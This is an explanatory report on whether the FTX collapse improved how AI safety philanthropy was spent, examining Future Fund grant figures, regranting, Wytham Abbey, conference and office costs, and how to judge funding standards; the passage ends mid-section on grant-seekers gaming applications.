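# The argument that the FTX collapse improved how AI safety money is spent

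## What is the argument, and which events is it about?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders funded one of the largest sources of grants for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. The grants stopped when the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. Some people argue that the collapse did some good as well as harm. They say money had been arriving so fast that funders and grantees had grown careless with it, and that the shortage made them careful again. Most accounts treat the collapse only as a loss.

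The argument is about how AI safety money was spent after a large part of it was lost in the FTX collapse. It is not a defence of FTX, which cost its customers billions.

### The exchange and its fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX in 2019, came to finance by way of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time. One of the movement's early ideas was "earning to give": take a highly paid job and donate the pay. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) gives this as the founder's own history. He set out at 20 to make as much as he could in order to give it away, worked as a trader, then started the exchange. By March 2022 his wealth on paper stood at $26 billion, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?*

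The FTX Future Fund opened to the public at the end of February 2022. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh made major contributions. Chief executive Nick Beckstead initially ran it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders.

The Future Fund paid for AI safety because its staff were longtermists, people who believe that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. A longtermist who also thinks AI could end or permanently cripple civilisation will give very high priority to preventing that. Funders came to use "longtermist" as a label for grants on AI, pandemics and similar risks. The fund's own list of interests was wider and included economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. When a reader asked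 whether the order of the list meant anything, the staff said it did not. They said they disagreed among themselves about priorities but had a "more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biological threats.

The fund's stated goal for its first year was to test ways of giving away a lot of money quickly. It looked for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It had no endowment, so it could keep its promises only as long as FTX could pay. As Inside Philanthropy recounts, Bankman-Fried told the *New York Times* in October 2022 that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he was not liquid enough to set money aside.

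### How much money, and how fast

At its launch, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could in principle manage $1 billion. It passed $100 million within four months. In its first public update, in June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, an average of more than $1 million a day since the launch.

| Area | Grants and investments | Money |
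|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million |
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million |
| All other areas | 95 | about $48 million |
| Total | 262 | about $132 million |

AI had the most grants of any area but only about 15 per cent of the money. Most of those grants (60 of the 76, worth $11 million) came through regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget from which they recommend grants with light review. These regrants ranged from $5 million for Ought, a group building a research assistant on top of a language model, to more than 20 awards of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research and study, mainly in AI safety. Another provided up to $490,000 for a nine-week course that would teach machine learning and safety to as many as 100 students. The fund also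 gave $1.5 million through its open call for applications to Lionel Levine's group at Cornell for work on the theory of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend.

Across all areas, 41 grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million of the total, while the 119 grants below $50,000 accounted for about $2 million. Whether the fund wasted its money therefore depends almost entirely on a few dozen large grants. A complaint that students and career-changers could get money too easily, even if entirely right, concerns a very small share of the budget, though it may still matter a great deal for who enters the field and with what expectations.

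The totals published after June differ. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), on the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, treats that $160 million as the staff's share and adds more than $50 million promised by regrantors. Inside Philanthropy puts the total at over $190 million. The totals may differ in what they count, since the June total included regrants and the September one perhaps did not. Of these sources, only the June update has a full breakdown. All the totals are better read as money committed than as money paid.

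*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news item that relies on the *New York Times*, reports that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. That is more than twice the highest total for the Future Fund's grants to all causes, so it must include something else, almost certainly the roughly $500 million that FTX spent on shares in the AI company Anthropic. Buying shares is not making a grant, so $530 million is the wrong figure for philanthropic spending on AI safety.

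Even $20 million was a lot relative to the size of the field at the time. Inside Philanthropy cites estimates by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that effective altruist donors were giving about $420 million a year before the fund existed and that about 10 per cent of their support went to risks from AI. Together, these estimates imply about $42 million a year for AI risks. The Future Fund had committed nearly half as much in under four months, though Todd's figures are rough and his categories surely do not match the fund's exactly. Observers expected the fund to supply as much as 40 per cent of all effective altruist grants to longtermist causes in 2022.

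### The collapse

In early November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). He denied wrongdoing, but a New York jury convicted him in November 2023.

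The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November, before the bankruptcy filing, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds 2022), though the Reuters summary dates the announcement a day later. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants, that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the money, and that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had committed. Some university researchers never received the money the fund had promised them. Others tried to return money before being ordered to, because they feared a clawback, in which a bankrupt estate legally recovers money paid out before the bankruptcy.

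The other large funder, Open Philanthropy, was pulling back in the same days. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. On 10 November 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments. He hoped it would last about a month and said the bar for grants would be higher afterwards. FTX was only part of the reason. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had also dropped, and Moskovitz's fortune fell from $21 billion in November 2021 to $12 billion a year later, according to Inside Philanthropy.

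In this report, *the boom* means the rapid growth of available longtermist money from 2021 until November 2022. *The contraction* means the fall in available money, and the tightening of grants, from that month through 2023.

### AI safety money and effective altruist money

Much of the early money for AI safety came from effective altruists, and the two communities shared funders, offices and people. The funders included Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which takes donations and makes mostly small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them in AI safety. Some organisations drew on several funders, including Lightcone, which ran offices and other infrastructure for the AI safety community. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Lightcone's staff explain that they had relied mainly on Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing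 Fund, another longtermist grantmaker, and that the Future Fund had also supplied "a bunch" in 2022.

The movement had recently been poor, which is partly why the boom felt like a change of character to those who lived through it. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) describes the Centre for Effective Altruism's first rented office, in 2013, as a badly lit basement room in an estate agent's, where about a dozen people worked for starting salaries of £15,000 a year. The centre could pay them only because MacAskill had lent it £7,000, his life savings.

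But effective altruism and AI safety overlap only partly. Most of the writing about extravagance, easy grants and reform after FTX is about effective altruism as a whole, which on Todd's estimates put 44 per cent of its money into global health and a tenth into AI. A story about a student club's travel budget is weak evidence about research grants in machine learning. Plenty of safety research also took place in companies and university departments that never depended on these funders, and what happened to the Future Fund is little evidence of how carefully those organisations spent. The inference from the movement to AI safety is strongest where the same funder made safety grants and other grants by the same process, as the Future Fund and the LTFF did, and weakest where the evidence is about the movement's social habits.

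### Four premises

Hardly anyone has set the argument out in full. Put together from its parts, it has four premises:

1. **Standards fell during the boom.** Money went on lavish expenses, careless grants and weak projects, and it drew people who had come for the money.
2. **Standards rose after the collapse.** Funders chose more carefully and grantees spent more carefully.
3. **The loss of money caused the rise.** Had FTX's money kept coming, standards would have stayed low, or risen much less.
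4. **The gains outweighed the harm**, meaning the good projects that ended, the people who left, the unpaid grants and the damaged reputations.

"Standards" can mean two things, which can change separately. A *funding bar* is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. A *spending culture* is the shared habits and norms about what money may be spent on, how carefully, and who has to justify it. The bar depends on how much money is available and how many opportunities compete for it. In its answers to questions about FTX, Open Philanthropy explained that if the FTX Foundation stopped funding people, Open Philanthropy would have to consider a substantially larger set of opportunities and so fund a lower percentage of them. It would not make some grants that it would once have made, and others might be smaller. Its bar went up because it had more opportunities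 to consider, which doesn't imply that the earlier grants were careless.

A funder's spending culture doesn't automatically change with its budget. A funder can halve the number of its grants and still check them as lightly as before, or keep careful habits after the money returns. A funding bar that rose because money was short, however, should fall again when money is plentiful. So if the collapse did any lasting good, it more likely did so by changing the culture than by raising the bar.

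### A weak form and a strong form

In its weak form the argument says that some good came of the collapse: by making money scarce, it improved the way AI safety money is spent. In its strong form it says that the field was better off, all told, than if FTX's money had kept coming. (The weak form needs a little content to be worth discussing. Almost any disaster does somebody some good, so the improvement has to be big enough to notice.)

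Even if the first three premises are all true, they establish only the weak form. For example, suppose a funder can choose from ten projects that cost $1 million each and are worth 10 units, 9 units and so on down to 1. With $10 million, it funds all ten, for a total value of 55 and an average of 5.5. If its budget is halved and it keeps the best five, the average rises to 8. The marginal grant, meaning the weakest one still funded and the first to go if the budget shrinks, is now worth 6 units instead of 1. The grants look much better, but the average rose because the funder dropped worthwhile projects, and the total value fell from 55 to 40.

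For the strong form to hold, something has to make up the missing 15 units. Perhaps some of the five abandoned projects did active harm, for example by speeding up dangerous technology or driving away better people. The combined value of all five would have to be below zero. Or perhaps scarcity improved the surviving projects, through closer attention or sharper plans, in which case they would have to become more than a third better. A mixture of the two would also work. Both explanations are possible, but the observation that standards rose doesn't establish either.

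Spending less can ordinarily also be defended because the unspent money remains available. A funder who holds back $5 million out of prudence may find a better use for it next year. That defense doesn't apply to the FTX collapse, because the money FTX had promised did not go into a reserve for later AI safety work.

### Who defends which form

Many writers made the complaint about the boom before FTX collapsed. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, the forum writer jenn lists well-received posts from spring 2022, including Nathan Young on feeling anxious about all the money (March), George Rosenfield on the dangers of "free-spending EA" (April) and Ben Kuhn, who thought the biggest risk was grift (May). Hindsight could not have influenced these writers, but they also cannot count as defenders of the argument, because there was not yet a collapse to approve of. jenn, who shares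 their worries and wrote afterwards, wishes for many reasons that FTX had neither committed fraud nor collapsed.

Karnofsky accepted that the loss of FTX would raise the bar for longtermist grants, which is most of what the second and third premises require concerning the bar. He presented this as a consequence to manage. So the parts of the weak form have backers, and the weak form is a natural conclusion from them, but it is much harder to find a prominent person who argues for the whole.

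No prominent funder, researcher or critic seems to have defended the strong form in public. The closest statement from inside AI safety came from Lightcone's leadership and is reproduced in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. The writer had come to think it likely enough "that building things in the space is harmful for the world" that Lightcone could no longer justify spending so much on work that "pretty indiscriminately" made the field grow. Someone confident of that would have a reason to welcome less money, because the lower half of the toy funder's list would then have negative value. The statement stops well short of this. Its writer was glad of Lightcone's overall effect, thought a return to the work quite possible, and was asking for room to think. Lightcone's list of its funders also has a sad face after the Future Fund's name.

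The strong form still deserves attention because it is easy to move from "grants are better than they were in 2022" to "we are better off than we were in 2022". The toy funder shows that the first can be true without the second. A funder persuaded of the strong form might turn good money away, and a new wave of money is on its way from people who work at Anthropic. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe writes that this prospect has left him feeling "back in the FTX era".

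### What evidence would count

One premise is that standards fell. A funder whose budget doubles should accept weaker grants at the margin, because otherwise useful work goes unfunded. The premise therefore needs more support than the fact that some people who got grants in 2022 would not have got them in 2018. It needs evidence of carelessness, such as grants that fell below the funder's own bar, claims that nobody checked, or expenses that recipients would have been embarrassed to explain. Records and complaints from before November 2022 deserve the most weight, since afterwards everyone had a reason to remember having had doubts. The premise would be much weaker if the 2022 grants achieved about as much per dollar as those made in years with less money.

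A higher rejection rate is very weak evidence for the premise that standards rose, because a funder with less money and more applicants must reject more of them whether or not its judgement has improved. A comparison of the results of grants made before and after the collapse would be better evidence, ideally with assessors who did not know which were which. Changes of practice would also count, such as a funder starting to publish its reasons or check on what earlier grantees did. It would count heavily against the premise if funders had cut whatever was easiest to cut, such as newcomers and applicants with no connections on the committee, and kept weak projects run by people they knew.

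The argument assumes that the loss of money caused the improvement. But the collapse was also a scandal, and embarrassment about fraud might have led people to examine their donors, strengthen their boards and stop renting expensive venues even if nobody had been short of cash. In that case the collapse would still have done some good, but the argument about scarcity would be wrong. Other changes around the same time could also have had an effect. Meta's shares had fallen, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, which changed who wanted to work on AI safety and why. Global health offers a rough comparison, because its effective altruist charities shared the scandal but depended far less on FTX. GiveWell, the movement's charity evaluator, directed $529 million to its recommended charities in 2021, most of it for global health. If reforms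 were as strong there as in AI safety, the scandal probably caused them. Reforms that appear only where the money vanished, and fade as it returns, suggest that scarcity was the cause, though the fading would also mean that the benefit was temporary.

One premise is that the gains outweighed the harm. Judging this requires measuring both in the same terms, and some of the harm can't be measured in money. Ryan Carey's early tally, *Putting things in perspective*, lists the name "effective altruism" among the things that the crisis badly damaged. Carey also warns against judging the whole movement by a single part, whether that part was badly or lightly hurt. The same warning applies to anyone who looks only at the grants that survived. The strongest support for the premise would be evidence that the abandoned projects were worthless or harmful, or that the good ones quickly found another funder.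 A long list of good projects that closed for lack of money would weaken it most.

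## Was spending lavish during the boom?

An expensive purchase is lavish only if something cheaper would have done the same job. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence of lavish spending, and some of the spending people complained about in 2021 and 2022 was expensive but not wasteful.

### What the money bought

In his April 2022 forum post on the dangers of "free-spending EA", George Rosenfeld recalled early meet-ups where people felt uneasy about eating in fancy restaurants because the money could have gone to charity. By 2022 student groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners, and people were telling organisers that an all-expenses-paid retreat was among the most useful things they could host. Several people asked him whether his transatlantic flights to a conference were a good use of the movement's money. He gave no figures for this spending. The groups promoted effective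 altruism in general, so their only link to AI safety is that some members might later work on it.

FTX itself offered the most exotic perk. In *FTX EA Fellowships* (2021), the FTX Foundation invited people who already had effective altruist jobs or projects to work from the Bahamas, where the exchange had its headquarters. It offered each fellow travel, up to six months' housing, a shared office and $10,000. With 10 to 25 places in the first round, the stipends came to between $100,000 and $250,000, and the housing may well have cost more. Fellows could work on any cause, including AI safety. One reader called the plan "insanely tone-deaf", while another thought $10,000 was too little. The fellows could already do their work at home, so FTX was paying mainly for them to be near FTX and each other.

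EA Global, the movement's main conference series, cost much more, though it covered every cause, not just AI safety. *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023), by the organisers at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), puts the cost of each event in 2022 and 2023 at roughly $2 million to $3.6 million, or $1,500 to $2,500 per attendee, before staff pay and other overheads. Donors covered most of it. The organisers blamed the high fixed costs of professional events in Britain and America. Their budget for London in 2023 was about £1.95 million, including £740,000 for catering, £533,000 for the venue and £110,000 for travel grants. Spending on catering and a venue isn't obviously lavish, but there was probably some slack, because the team later cut the average cost per attendee from about $2,000 to about $1,600 in a year, according to *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities*.

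Lightcone's Berkeley offices, a perk specific to AI safety, opened in August 2021 and housed research groups including FAR and AI Impacts. Rent came to about $70,000 a month, food and drink to $35,000 and contractors to $5,000. Lightcone had several funders, so none of them deserves all the credit or blame. Its staff later said the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, which would mean an overpayment of about $23,000 a month. Lightcone had started in a WeWork so it could open within three weeks, and stayed to keep the option of leaving at short notice.

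Lightcone also bought a run-down Berkeley hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, to use as a venue and office, with a loan of about $16 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It then spent $6.25 million on renovation in about a year, including some staff pay, and estimated that $3.2 million of this went into the property's value.

There is much less evidence of lavish salaries. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised Open Philanthropy's support for doctoral students who cared about the long-run effects of AI: $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs. That is comfortable for a doctoral student, but it would not make anyone rich. The Atlas Fellowship's $50,000 awards to high-school students were larger, but they weren't pay for a job. When forum users worried that running local groups had become a cushy career, the director of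 the German branch replied that it still paid less than he and his peers could earn elsewhere. Pay had certainly risen since the movement's early years, but it had started so low that almost any increase would look generous.

### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey is a manor house near Oxford with 25 acres of gardens and parkland. Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity that then housed CEA, bought it in April 2022 as a venue for workshops and conferences. In Civil Society's *£15m Oxford property purchase not funded by failed crypto platform, says charity* (2023), the charity said that none of the money had come from FTX or anyone affiliated with it. Open Philanthropy paid for the house, and Good Ventures lists two grants totalling £17,324,697, about $23.2 million, for its purchase, renovation and running. FTX did fund the charity in other ways, so the headline of Civil Society's *Historic manor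 house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) is fair in calling the charity crypto-backed, but it misleadingly suggests that crypto money paid for the house.

The grants were loosely linked to AI safety. Open Philanthropy classed them as support for the community working to reduce global catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. At least one research retreat there, in 2023, was about AI alignment.

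FTX did affect the Wytham purchase indirectly. The Open Philanthropy officer who investigated the grant later explained that when her team committed the money in November 2021, it thought there was more funding than good ways to use it. The team was experimenting with approving ready-made proposals by default if they fitted its priorities. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, recalled that FTX's huge commitments had made money look abundant and lowered the bar for grants. The purchase is therefore fairly good evidence that the boom loosened standards at a funder FTX didn't control, though it shows little about how FTX spent its own money.

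Because the charity could resell the house, the officer's team put the real cost in the low millions of dollars, rather than at the full purchase price. They thought they were unlikely to lose most of the investment. They also questioned at the time whether the process was moving too fast and whether someone should look harder at the property's condition and value.

*Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* reports that the charity completed the sale on 11 November 2025 for £5.95 million. If the charity had spent the grants in full, the venue cost about £11.4 million net, or roughly $15 million at the exchange rate of the grants, several times the estimate. Rented venues for comparable events had often cost $30,000 to $100,000 each. Even at $100,000 per rental, Wytham would have had to replace about 150 rentals to save $15 million, and it operated for two years at most.

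Max Daniel, who led Open Philanthropy's later evaluation, judged that the venue's benefits did not justify its running costs under the funding bar in force after November 2022, but would have done so comfortably under the old bar. In that comparison, he set aside the cost of having so much capital tied up in the building. His evaluation therefore shows that the venue was worth running by the standards of 2021 once somebody had bought it, but it doesn't show that it was worth buying. The doubts people had in 2021 now look better founded than the decision to buy it.

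Berger was not much troubled that the grant fell short of the higher bar set later. He thought a funder with no such grants would have been spending too timidly before the bar rose. He did regret missing how a building that people could mock as an "effective altruist castle" would hurt the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it.

### How the spending looked

Rosenfeld had made much the same point before FTX collapsed. He believed most of the spending was probably worthwhile and was glad of the money. But he was answering objections about spending more often than the standard objections to the movement's ideas. Flying students to conferences and putting them up in an Airbnb for the weekend looked wasteful and self-serving to many people. A movement that asks people to compare every use of money with the best alternative is especially open to this charge. Rosenfeld noted that every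 $5,000 or so spent on speculative longtermist projects could statistically have saved a life.

He worried most that people who care a great deal about waste, the sort of people the movement wanted, would be among the first to leave, while those who like free trips would stay. He also worried that the perks would bias people's judgement about longtermism. He had heard complaints about the spending from committed members, hostile outsiders, and a sympathetic student who might otherwise have become more involved. He suggested modest remedies such as cheaper hotels, earlier bookings, and rough published estimates of what a retreat achieves for its cost.

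One commenter pointed out that his evidence was a collection of conversations and asked for a proper survey. An organiser from Harvard's group then shared results from an anonymous survey of participants in its all-expenses-paid spring retreat. Eighteen people rated how uncomfortable the spending made them on a scale from 1 to 10. The mean was 3.1, the median was 3 and the most common answer was 1. Nobody mentioned the cost in the open questions, and several suggestions would have made the next retreat more expensive. Asked whether the retreat had made them want to be part of the community more or less, people gave a mean score of 8.3.

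One person scored their discomfort at 9 but may have read the scale backwards, since they also praised the arrangements and suggested adding daily Covid tests. If they meant 2, the mean falls to about 2.7.

The organiser acknowledged that the survey was biased because everyone surveyed had chosen to come on a free retreat. This makes it very weak evidence against Rosenfeld's argument, because he was worried about people who stay away. If those people had already left, he would also expect the ones who remained to be relaxed about the money. The survey is evidence against a different claim, that the spending upset the people it was spent on.

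Thrift can put people off too. One commenter doubted the movement at first because its members wouldn't spend money on retreats and salaries that they had reason, by their own logic, to think were worth it. Another, who had done some hiring, heard candidates ask why the pay was so high less often than they asked why, if the work mattered so much, it wasn't above market rates. These are also anecdotes, and nobody seems to have measured whether thrift or lavish spending put off more people.

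### The case for spending more

MacAskill gave the fullest defence of the spending in his forum post of May 2022. He began by arguing that the movement could now fail either by doing harm with its money, through funding bad projects or spoiling its own culture, or by not turning the money into anything useful. People notice the first failure much more easily. Critics attack an organisation for wasting a grant, but they rarely blame anyone for not founding one that ought to exist. MacAskill thought the second failure might be more likely.

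On this view, habits from the basement years had to change. When a charity can barely pay its staff, it makes sense for them to eat cheap baguettes and hummus every day. When money is plentiful and capable people are scarce, the same thrift uses up their time to save money. A commenter on Rosenfeld's post gave two examples: people who earn more than $50 an hour but won't hire a cleaner, and a student group that refuses to pay for a bigger table at a recruitment fair even though it would bring in more members.

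MacAskill accepted much of the critics' case. Living on rice and beans is a costly signal, meaning behaviour that shows commitment because it wouldn't be worthwhile for someone uncommitted. An outsider who sees someone flying business class can't tell whether they are saving time for important work or just like comfort, so he thought suspicion was quite rational. He wanted people to avoid luxury on campuses and to stop joking about money. But he also pointed out that spending can look more lavish than it is. People complained when one organisation held a conference at a very grand venue, but the venue belonged to a charitable foundation and was comparatively cheap.

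Frugal appearances can also mislead. MacAskill praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Corolla, but a modest car is a nearly worthless signal from a billionaire, because he gives up nothing he would miss.

I find the general argument hard to fault as far as it goes.

 The trouble starts when somebody has to put a number on it.

### What is an hour worth?

A $500 convenience that saves a researcher ten hours, such as a direct flight instead of a cheap one with long stopovers, is worth buying if the researcher's work is worth more than $50 an hour. Many skilled people's work is worth well over that, and making them take the cheap flight for the sake of appearances would be a waste.

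But the calculation depends on two guesses, the hours saved and the value of an hour, and the buyer usually makes both. If the researcher values an hour at $500, the same ten hours justify spending $5,000. If only two of the ten hours would have gone on work, the $500 flight is justified only if an hour is worth more than $250. Safety research has no market price and its results may take years to show, so it is very hard to prove anyone's figure wrong. Someone who sincerely believes that their work might help prevent the end of civilisation can justify almost any purchase by setting the value of an hour high enough.

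Whether Lightcone's offices were worth their cost depends heavily on a guess about how much they raised productivity. A critic of the spending supposed that 30 people worked there full time and would each have been a third less productive elsewhere. The offices would then have added ten person-months of research every month, at $11,000 per person-month, which may be a fair price. If people would have been only a tenth less productive elsewhere, the offices would have added three person-months, at nearly $37,000 each.

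The same problem affects estimates of what events achieve. An EA Global organiser defended the conferences by reporting that one attendee would probably have given up $5 million in donations for the contacts made at a single event in Boston. The attendee did not have to pay, so the figure cost nothing to give. MacAskill calculated that spending $200 on someone's introductory retreat breaks even if it has one chance in 500,000 of producing a donor who gives $100 million. By the same arithmetic, $20,000 a head breaks even at one chance in 5,000. He warned against reading his sum as permission to spend more than necessary, but he also thought the real odds were far better than break-even, and his leading example of such a donor was Bankman-Fried. (He said the returns looked very good even without FTX.)

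A tougher test is whether the funder could have saved the same time for less money. The value of an hour is the most anyone should pay to save it, and a careful buyer will often pay much less. If an assistant could do ten hours of a researcher's errands for $300, then a $500 service that does the same is a bad buy, even if the researcher's time is worth $5,000 an hour.

### How large were the perks?

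No funder published a total for perks, so the best available comparison is rough. CEA (2022) counted 2,843 people at EA Global conferences in the year to June 2022. At $1,500 to $2,500 per person, the conferences would have cost $4.3 million to $7.1 million. The table compares this and the other known sums with Todd's estimate of $420 million a year for all effective altruist giving before the Future Fund.

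| Spending | Rough cost | Share of $420 million |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global, one year | $4.3–7.1 million | 1.0–1.7% |
| Lightcone's offices, one year, with staff time | $1.4 million | 0.3% |
| Bahamas stipends, first round | $0.1–0.25 million | under 0.1% |
| Rose Garden Inn renovation, about one year | $6.25 million | 1.5% |
| Wytham Abbey, both grants | $23.2 million | 5.5% |

Conferences, offices and stipends come to about 2 per cent. Adding the two buildings brings the total to 8 or 9 per cent, although part of that money went into property the owners could sell. The table leaves out student dinners, regional conferences, housing in the Bahamas and whatever part of salaries was excessive, so the true share was higher. Adding the Future Fund's own grants to the $420 million would lower it, though.

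The spending on buildings looks larger relative to AI safety spending alone. Lightcone spent about $8.5 million in roughly a year on its hotel and rented premises. That equals 14 per cent of about $62 million, the sum of Todd's implied figure for AI risks and the Future Fund's first AI grants. (Donors may have counted some of Lightcone's spending as community building, so this compares sizes and is not a true share.) Cancelling every free dinner and booking cheaper flights would have saved fairly little. The large sums went on property, where a few people made the decisions and could have asked for a survey and a second valuation.

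## Did grants become too easy to get?

Many people remember 2022 as the year when almost anyone with an AI safety project could get it funded. Abraham Rowe, in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, recalls a "lowering of the bar" then. Yet the Future Fund rejected 96 per cent of the applications to its public call. Only about a fifth of the fund's money went out through that call, however. The fund published no rejection rate for the rest, some of which was available in three days to anyone who could convince the right person.

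### The Future Fund's three routes

The FTX Future Fund made grants in three ways. In the open call, anyone could apply during the three weeks from 28 February 2022. In regranting, more than 100 chosen people recommended grants. In staff-led grantmaking, the fund's employees funded projects they found and liked. The fund's June 2022 update gives the figures for each, except the averages, which are calculated from the totals.

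| | Open call | Regranting | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 1,700 | not published | not published |
| Grants and investments | 69 | 168 | 25 |
| Money | about $27 million | about $31 million | about $73 million |
| Average size | $390,000 | $185,000 | $2.9 million |
| Of which AI | 15 ($5 million) | 60 ($11 million) | 1 ($5 million) |
| Acceptance rate | 4% | not published | not published |
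| Usual decision time | about two weeks | within 72 hours | not published |

By May 2022, enough people thought the FTX Future Fund was reckless that Nick Beckstead, who ran it, replied publicly in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund’s approach to grantmaking*. He denied that the procedure was roughly "YOLO #sendit". Two people had reviewed every application to the open call, and two or more specialists had looked at most of the successful ones. Before a typical grant went out, a staff member or regrantor recommended it and a staff member screened it for legal, publicity and other risks. Another staff member then had to endorse it, and there was an independent final check. But the staff rarely estimated cost-effectiveness, making rough estimates mainly when they disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area at all.

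Two reviews of each of the 1,700 applications come to 3,400 readings. The fund had a handful of staff and a little over a dozen outside advisers. If 20 people had shared the work evenly, each would have read 170 applications in little more than a month. The workload was manageable because most applications had little to do with the fund's aims and the staff could reject them quickly. They spent much of their time arguing about borderline cases, and about 12 per cent of applications took longer than the promised fortnight.

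The staff were lukewarm about the open call afterwards. It had taken about twice as long as they hoped, and they thought an hour spent on their other work produced more than twice as much value as an hour spent on the call. They had wanted technology founders from outside the movement to start new projects, but most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working in the field. One reader pointed out that three weeks is not long for an outsider with a full-time job to hear about the call and come up with a plan. The staff had also asked for projects that could grow very large, but instead received requests for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars up front. They had no plans for another call in the next few months.

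Staff-led grants went about as the fund's staff had expected. They thought the grants were pretty good and that other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway. Five of the largest came to about $46 million, including $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, another longtermist grantmaker, and about $14 million for CEA. Effective altruist funders already knew these organisations well, so nobody needed to worry that they were impostors, but funders may not press familiar organisations very hard about what they will do with the money. Staff-led grants made up more than half of the fund's spending, and they are the grants where outsiders know least about how carefully the fund made its decisions.

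### What the 4 per cent shows

The open call's scores are more informative than its acceptance rate. First reviewers gave 20 per cent of applications at least 6 out of 10, a score that meant an application deserved fairly close consideration. The fund accepted 18 per cent of these, or about 61 out of 340, and they made up nearly nine in ten of its 69 successful applicants. But it turned down more than four in five applicants whom its own reviewers had thought worth a close look, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost anyone could get funded.

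The 4 per cent acceptance rate alone would prove much less, because the rate depends on who applies. A commenter on Beckstead's post noted that a Walmart in Washington reportedly rejected 97.4 per cent of its job applicants in 2014, which doesn't show that Walmart was more selective than the Future Fund. A well-publicised call with a short form attracts many hopeless applications, and rejecting them makes the funder look strict. The fund's staff said that the acceptance rate for proposals squarely within their priorities was "much higher", but they gave no number. If every successful application came from the best-scoring fifth, the rate for that fifth would still be only about 20 per cent. An AI safety researcher with a sensible plan may have had a better chance than that.

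A low acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the accepted projects were good enough. If only 2 per cent of the applications deserved money, a funder that accepted 4 per cent was too generous.

### Three days and one regrantor

The complaint about easy money applies most strongly to regranting, the fund's favourite way of giving out money. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (February 2022) explained that large funders often don't know about the best opportunities and that people with local knowledge might. The fund began with about 20 regrantors and expanded to more than 100 in April. Each could recommend grants totalling between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and the fund set aside more than $100 million for the trial.

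The regrantor decided whether a project was worth the money. The fund then checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruist community, usually within 72 hours. It paid regrantors partly according to how much they granted, but tried to balance this by also paying for the quality of their grants, judged partly by whether the fund later supported the same projects itself.

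The staff estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, even without giving the regrantors the benefit of the doubt. The fund made the rest, about $6 million of the $31 million, because it trusted the regrantors' judgement. Some of that money may have been very well spent, since the programme was meant to find projects the staff would have missed or misjudged. The staff thought few of the grants looked wasteful, but said it was too early to tell. The fund was assessing its own grants after a few months, so its findings are only modestly reassuring.

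More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, even though the fund would have paid them to make some. This counts against the idea that regrantors gave money away carelessly, though a few very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more.

The fund did not publish a list of its regrantors. Readers of the June update who defended the secrecy said that applicants would otherwise swamp the regrantors, flatter them and tailor proposals to their known opinions. One had heard from a former grantmaker who quit partly because of the flattery. But secrecy could also make grants too easy to get for people with the right connections and too hard for others. A student who knew a regrantor could have money within days, while an equally good student elsewhere might not know whom to ask. The open call had given the second student another way to apply, but it had closed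 by June.

### Did the money attract pretenders?

The best-known warning is CitizenTen's *The vultures are circling*, which *The funding conversation we left unfinished* dates to April 2022. CitizenTen, a pseudonymous forum user, knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds with grants of six or seven figures. The post describes people boasting online that they had faked interest in a cause to get a grant, and Discord chat servers created to share ways of gaming applications. CitizenTen feared that people would increasingly say whatever they thought the funders wanted to hear.

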